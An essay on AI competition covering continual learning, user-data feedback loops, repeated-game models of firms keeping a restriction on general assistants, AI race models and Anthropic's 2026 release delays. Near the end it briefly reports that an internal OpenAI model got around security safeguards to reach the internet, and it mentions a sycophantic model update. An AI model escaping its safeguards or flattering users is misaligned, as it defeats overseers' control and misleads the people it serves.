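The past could be a poor guide to the future if models begin to learn from their work as people do. Today's models can work out a lot during a conversation, but their parameters normally stay the same. In a new session, a model may repeat a mistake that an engineer explained to it the day before.

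In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), Patel compared this with teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each one leaves after the first mistake, and the next has to play well just from reading notes about what went wrong. People become valuable at work largely because they build up context, notice their own failures and get better with practice.

The remedy is continual learning, in which a model keeps improving after deployment without losing what it already knows. Patel argued that this would give AI an advantage no human worker has, because copies of one model could do different jobs and combine what they learned. The model would in effect learn every job at once, and it might become superintelligent through wide deployment even if researchers discovered no better algorithms after that.

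Learning on the job would make the number of users, or at least the number of jobs, much more important. If it tripled the value of user data, and users responded to quality as before, a loop gain of 0.3 would become 0.9. An initial lead would then eventually grow to 10 times its original size instead of 1.43 times. Even if user data has added little in the past, we could infer very little from that about the effect of learning on the job.

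In *Thoughts on AI Progress* (December 2025), Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually and did not think the first developer to achieve it would dominate the market. Chat data and other supposed sources of a self-reinforcing lead had done little to reduce competition, perhaps because ideas spread between companies through staff, rumours and reverse engineering. But what a model learns inside thousands of workplaces would be harder to copy than an algorithm, unless competitors could recover it from the model's answers.

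By 2026, commercial products did some of what Patel described. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) advertises an Active Memory that tracks what matters to each user. Assistants commonly provide memory by saving notes and giving them to the model later, so what they learn from one user helps only that user. Cursor comes closer by frequently retraining Composer on many programmers' work, but the published gains from this were small.

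One technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a model already knows. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught new facts to a small language model. After ordinary fine-tuning, its score on general knowledge questions fell by 89%. They then tried a model with a large table of memory slots and changed only the slots that the new facts used unusually heavily. This model learned the new facts equally well, and its score fell by 11%.

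That is impressive progress, but remembering facts is easier than improving at a job. When an AI agent helps design a chip, it may take months to see whether its advice was good, and by then hundreds of other decisions have affected the result.

A model that keeps changing is also harder to test. OpenAI took two days to notice how sycophantic its April 2025 update was. A model updated every hour would have gone through dozens of versions in that time. A developer could test each version before release, as Cursor does, but thorough tests would slow down the learning.

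Customers may be the greatest obstacle to pooling what AI agents learn. Suppose a chipmaker's agent discovers a better way to remove heat. If the agent's developer adds that lesson to the model for everyone, the chipmaker's competitors get it too. The chipmaker would gain a little from other companies' lessons whether or not it shared its own, so it has good reason to refuse and hope that the others share theirs. If every customer reasons this way, each agent learns only for its own customer, and no developer gets ahead by pooling lessons.

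Developers can try to buy permission to use customers' data. OpenAI, for example, has offered some API customers free daily usage if they let it train on their traffic. That may persuade a small software company, but a chipmaker won't share its best designs for a few dollars' worth of tokens.

Technical safeguards might persuade more of them. Google's phone keyboard uses federated learning, in which each phone trains on what its owner types and sends back changes to the model instead of the text. Adding noise to those changes makes it very hard to recover what any one person wrote. This works well for common words, because millions of people type them. It would work badly for a cooling method that only one company knows, because noise strong enough to hide the method would also prevent the model from learning it.

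## How does a capability gap change the cost of keeping a restriction?

A capability gap makes a restriction more expensive to keep if the gap affects the work that a technical-only firm sells. Suppose a general assistant learns from its users to be friendlier and to write better cover letters. Those improvements give a chipmaker with a cooling problem no reason to change suppliers, so the technical-only firm gives up income from the public but keeps its own market. If the assistant also gets better at physics and at planning experiments, the firm starts to lose customers like the chipmaker too.

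Suppose the firm earns $100 million a year from engineers and could earn another $50 million from the public. If the gap covers only everyday tasks, the restriction costs the firm $50 million a year. If a gap in technical tasks also drives away 5% of its engineering income in the first year and 25% in the fifth, the restriction costs $55 million in the first year and $75 million in the fifth. These totals assume that the restriction caused the whole technical gap. If the rival leads because it has better researchers, launching a general assistant won't bring the engineers back, so the income lost from them is no reason to drop the restriction.

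Firms with general assistants already compete for scientists as users. In February 2025, Google introduced its AI co-scientist, which uses several Gemini-based agents to propose and criticise research hypotheses. Anthropic followed that October with Claude for Life Sciences, which connects Claude to laboratories' record-keeping software and to databases of research papers. Both products use the same families of models as the public assistants, so any general improvement in reasoning reaches scientists too. A firm that serves only technical users therefore can't count on having that market to itself, though these products don't show that the public's conversations made the models good at science.

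However, a specialist firm can evidently keep many customers after general models overtake it, at least for a while. In a 2026 comparison published in *Nature Medicine*, 12 US clinicians judged answers to medical questions without knowing which system had written them. They rated general models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic above OpenEvidence and UpToDate, two specialised medical tools. Yet more than 65% of US physicians were using OpenEvidence that spring.

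### When two firms keep to a restriction

Economists use the repeated prisoners' dilemma to study agreements that no outside authority enforces. In this example, two technical-only firms have promised not to launch a general assistant, and each firm decides every year whether to keep the promise. The payoffs below are in arbitrary units.

| What happens in a year | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
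| Both keep to the restriction | 3 | 3 |
| A defects alone | 5 | 0 |
| Both offer general assistants | 1 | 1 |

If the firms faced this choice only once, each would do better by breaking the promise, whatever the other did. Both would then get a payoff of 1, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. If they face the choice repeatedly, they can avoid this outcome, because each can make its restraint depend on the other's. Suppose each firm keeps the promise as long as the other does, but permanently switches to offering a general assistant once the other launches one.

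Let δ be the weight a firm gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. A firm that always keeps the restriction gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A firm that defects gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the restriction pays at least as well if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so restraint holds if

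δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is what a firm gains in the year it defects, and the denominator is how much its payoff drops when the other firm responds.

A lasting capability gap makes that drop smaller. Suppose the defector spends a year as the only firm serving the public, and the users, data and income it gains keep it ahead, so that it gets 2 a year after the collapse instead of 1. The threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or about 0.67. If the head start brings the defector 3 a year, the threshold becomes 2/2, and no weight below 1 is enough. The defector then gets as much after its rival responds as it did under the restriction, and keeps the extra 2 from the first year. Above 3, it is better off in every year than under the restriction.

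The weight δ depends on a firm's patience, the chance that the restriction will end, and how quickly the other firm can respond to a defection. If a firm could earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere and sees a 20% chance each year that the restriction will end for a reason other than defection, δ is 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73. That is high enough to sustain restraint in both of the cases where restraint is possible. But if the other firm takes two years to notice a defection and launch its own assistant, each period lasts two years and δ falls to 0.73², or about 0.53, which sustains restraint only if the head start disappears.

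A head start may also fade gradually. The table shows the threshold if the defector gets 2 a year for some time after the collapse and 1 a year after that.

| How long the head start lasts after the collapse | Weight needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| No time | 0.50 |
| 1 year | 0.56 |
| 3 years | 0.62 |
| 5 years | 0.64 |
| Permanently | 0.67 |

Most of the increase comes from the first few years. A firm with a weight of 0.6 would keep the restriction if a head start lasted one year but break it if it lasted three.

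A fine can offset a head start if the head start isn't too valuable. A fine worth 1 reduces the payoff from defecting alone to 4. If the defector then gets 2 a year, the threshold falls back to (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or 0.5. But if the head start is worth 3.5 a year and the weight is 0.9, defection brings an extra 2 at once and later gains worth another 4.5, so a single fine would have to exceed 6.5 to deter defection. A regulator would do better to fine the firm every year or make it withdraw the product.

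### What the game leaves out

The largest omission is the firms that never joined. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all have general assistants, so a restriction that begins with a few specialist firms will face outside competition from the start. The outsiders take some of the members' technical customers, which might reduce the payoff from mutual restraint to 2. They also crowd the public market, so defecting alone might bring only 3. Because the public already has plenty of assistants, another member's entry does a defector little further harm, and the defector might get 1.8 after the restriction collapses. Outside competition reduces the reward for defecting, but it reduces the members' ability to punish a defector more. The threshold is then (3 − 2)/(3 − 1.8), or 0.83.

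The game also assumes that each firm can see what the other does. In June 2026, Anthropic objected that firms could secretly break a pause in AI development. It wrote that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, as quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. Violations of a technical-only restriction would be easier to detect, at least if it covers products, because a firm cannot serve millions of people in secret. But a firm could secretly train a model on human conversations and wait for the right moment to release it, which would shorten the time between deciding to defect and getting its first customers.

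A known end date would undermine restraint altogether. If both firms knew that the restriction would expire in 2030, neither could lose future cooperation by breaking it in the final year. Each would therefore expect the other to break it then, so neither would have a reason to keep it the year before, and so on back to the present. A firm that expects the first developer of superintelligence to win permanently may reason similarly, because it sees little chance that rivals could punish it later.

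Treating the two firms as equal is also a simplification. A firm with strong laboratory customers might get 4 from mutual restraint, while one that is struggling to sell to engineers might get 2. The weaker firm has more reason to break the promise, and the agreement ends if it does.

### Three paths for the gap

The payoffs above stay fixed from year to year, but the capability gap behind them may change. If a firm with a general assistant solves 60 more of the 1,000 chip-design problems than a technical-only firm after a year, the next four years could go like this.

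| Year | Constant gap | Growing, then level | Growing without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 60 | 105 | 135 |
| 4 | 60 | 113 | 203 |
| 5 | 60 | 116 | 304 |

With a constant gap, a technical-only firm that waits another year to enter the public market loses that year's income, but entry becomes no harder. No year is therefore especially tempting, although defecting at the start is still most profitable because the firm collects the benefits for longest. A late entrant can catch up if it wins enough users, since user data lose value as they age, but not if the incumbent keeps those users for other reasons, as Google has done in search.

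If the gap grows and then levels off, the pressure to defect is greatest in the early years. Waiting from the first year to the second adds 30 problems to the gap, whereas waiting from the fourth to the fifth adds about 4. A firm that expects this path and wants to defect should do so while the gap is still growing quickly. After that, waiting adds little, and an entrant has a nearly fixed gap to close, although it may have to sell cheaply for years before it catches up. Designers of a restriction could therefore give technical-only firms most of their subsidies or computing grants at the start.

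The second and third columns are identical for the first two years, so a firm deciding at the end of the second year cannot tell from the scores whether its rival's lead will stop near 120 problems or pass 300. The decision matters most during this period, and a cautious firm may drop the restriction in case the lead keeps growing.

If the gap grows without limit, a firm gains most by breaking the restriction on the first day, when it can still be the leader. Each year it waits sets it back more than the last, and it never catches up unless something else changes, such as a new training method. After enough years, launching an assistant may no longer be worth the expense. The firm would then keep the restriction because it had nothing to gain by breaking it, and a regulator might see that as a success.

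Patience normally helps an agreement last, but it can hurt one if the reward for defecting keeps growing. Suppose each firm still gets 3 a year under mutual restraint, while a defector gets 2 in the first year after the collapse and 0.1 more each year after that. Restraint then holds only if the discount factor δ is between about 0.73 and 0.88. A less patient firm defects for the immediate gain, and a more patient one defects because it gives more weight to distant years, when its lead will be much larger. If the defector's payoff grows by 1 each year instead, no value of δ sustains restraint.

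### How fast catch-up helps

Suppose a technical-only firm responds to a defection by launching its own assistant when it is G problems behind, and then closes a share r of the remaining gap each year. Adding up the gaps over all the years gives

G + G(1 − r) + G(1 − r)² + … = G/r

If the firm starts 60 problems behind and closes a fifth of the gap each year, the yearly gaps add up to 300. If it closes half each year, they add up to 120, and if it closes four fifths, 75. This total measures both what the firm loses by waiting and what the defector gains by going first, so faster catch-up reduces both and makes the restriction easier to keep.

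A firm may break a restriction it would rather keep because it suspects that its rival is about to. Knowing that it could recover within months also reduces this fear of being second, so the firm can wait and see. Based on the earlier estimates of computing power, recovery would take between four months and more than a year for firms as large as Anthropic and OpenAI, and much longer for a small one.

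Catching up requires something to copy or buy, however, and a defector could keep its best model private. A law that forbids every technical-only firm to launch an assistant would also stop these firms from catching up with a foreign rival by launching one, no matter how quickly they could otherwise have done so.

### What theory says about learning and races

Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, analysed two firms that sell slightly different products to a series of buyers and whose costs fall with each sale. They found conditions under which the leader's advantage reinforces itself. But they also constructed counterexamples in which it doesn't, even in a simple case where a firm has learned all it can after two sales. So knowing that a firm learns from its customers isn't enough to tell which of the three paths its lead will follow.

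Cabral and Riordan also found that if a leader's advantage keeps strengthening as its lead grows, learning leaves the firms worse off than if neither could learn, although society as a whole gains. A natural explanation is that both firms cut prices to win early sales, and the price war costs them more than the lead is worth. Firms would then share an interest in a restriction that keeps them all out of the public market, but each would also have an interest in breaking it, because a firm that enters alone gets the learning without the price war. Under the restriction, the public would miss out on cheaper and better assistants.

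In their model, if a firm can save its fixed costs by leaving the market, the leader may set very low prices to drive its rival out. A general-assistant firm could do this in the technical market by using income from the public to subsidize cheap engineering tools. If it drives out the technical-only firm, that firm can no longer threaten to respond to a defection.

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, asked whether the firm in front works harder than the one behind. Several effects oppose each other, but competition tends to move towards the arrangement that gives the two firms the largest combined profit. If that arrangement is one dominant firm charging high prices, the gap tends to grow, because the leader gains more by pulling away than the other firm would gain by catching up. If the firms earn more in total by serving different customers, say one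 selling to the public and the other to laboratories, this effect would tend to keep them in separate markets. Whether a restriction is stable then depends partly on how much the two groups of customers want the same thing.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a more dangerous kind of competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

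Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one leads by an amount d in ability. The follower can win by taking d less care than the leader, which gives it s − d. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It is indifferent when these are equal, so the leader can afford a safety level of

s = d/e

up to a maximum of 1. If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.5 lets the leader be completely safe.

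This can be true even though a lasting gap makes restraint harder in the repeated game, because the two models describe different moments. Evenly matched firms have a strong reason to defect if the winner's lead will last, while a firm that already has a comfortable lead can give some of it up and still be ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities, because a team that knows the race is close takes more risks. This is a reason for inspectors enforcing a restriction not to publish everything they check. The members need proof that nobody is preparing a general assistant, but they don't necessarily need to know how good everyone's chip-design model is.

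### What Anthropic gave up by delaying models

No leading developer has given up its general assistant, so the closest evidence comes from firms that have withheld models. Anthropic did this twice in 2026, both times when it was leading or close to leading in capability.

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, after it had strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it gave access only to a few partners, who used the models to defend against such attacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic was saying that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. A rival had therefore nearly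 caught up on that skill in about eight months, and Anthropic had kept Mythos from general release for half of that time.

The other case was still under way at the end of November. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei called these "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment" but gave no amount in the passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

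A separate decision delayed pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). These moves take staff time away from research rather than reducing sales.

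The pause in releases cost Anthropic less than a technical-only restriction would have, because the company could keep selling its existing models. It kept its customers, their feedback and most of its income, and lost only the extra sales that newer models would have brought. For scale, 1% of its third-quarter revenue was $170 million. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But rumours that the company had found ways to defeat encryption had spread over the preceding weekend, so the rise can't be attributed to the delay alone.

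Anthropic did state a cost in its dispute with the US Defense Department. In February, it refused the department's request to remove limits on military uses of Claude. The government then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, asserting that these actions would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A large customer that can punish a firm can evidently make keeping a restriction cost far more than ordinary competition does.

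A developer can still use a model it holds back from release. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff were heavily using an unreleased model for coding, agentic work and generating data. A firm that does this gives up revenue and user feedback, but the model still helps with its research, including by generating training data that might otherwise come from users.

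Forecasters who modelled Anthropic's new measures expected them to slow research only slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thought this was a small underestimate. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The estimated delays are short because researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from one forecasting model and depend on its assumptions about how far AI will automate research. If they are roughly right, a firm can give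 up much of its early use of new models without falling far behind in capability, which is encouraging for technical-only firms that keep their research going.

Amodei argues that restraint also brings benefits. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that the companies they turned down became interested in the practice after a few recruits told them the reason. In the repeated game, this would raise the payoff from restraint. If the payoff rose from 3 to 3.5, the threshold would fall from 0.67 to 0.5 when the defector gets 2 a year, which cancels the effect of the lasting head start. But Amodei doesn't say how many firms changed their behaviour, and he has an obvious interest in making the claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds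 that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice.

OpenAI was slowing down as well. In September, it had delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). A firm loses less ground by pausing if its closest rival also pauses. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

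Anthropic had already changed one of its own promises in a way that fits this account. In 2023 it pledged never to train a model unless adequate safety measures were in place. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and its revised policy commits it only to matching its competitors' safety efforts, according to The Next Web. Much like the strategy of the two firms in the repeated game, Anthropic's promise now depends on what its competitors do, so it protects the public only as well as they do.
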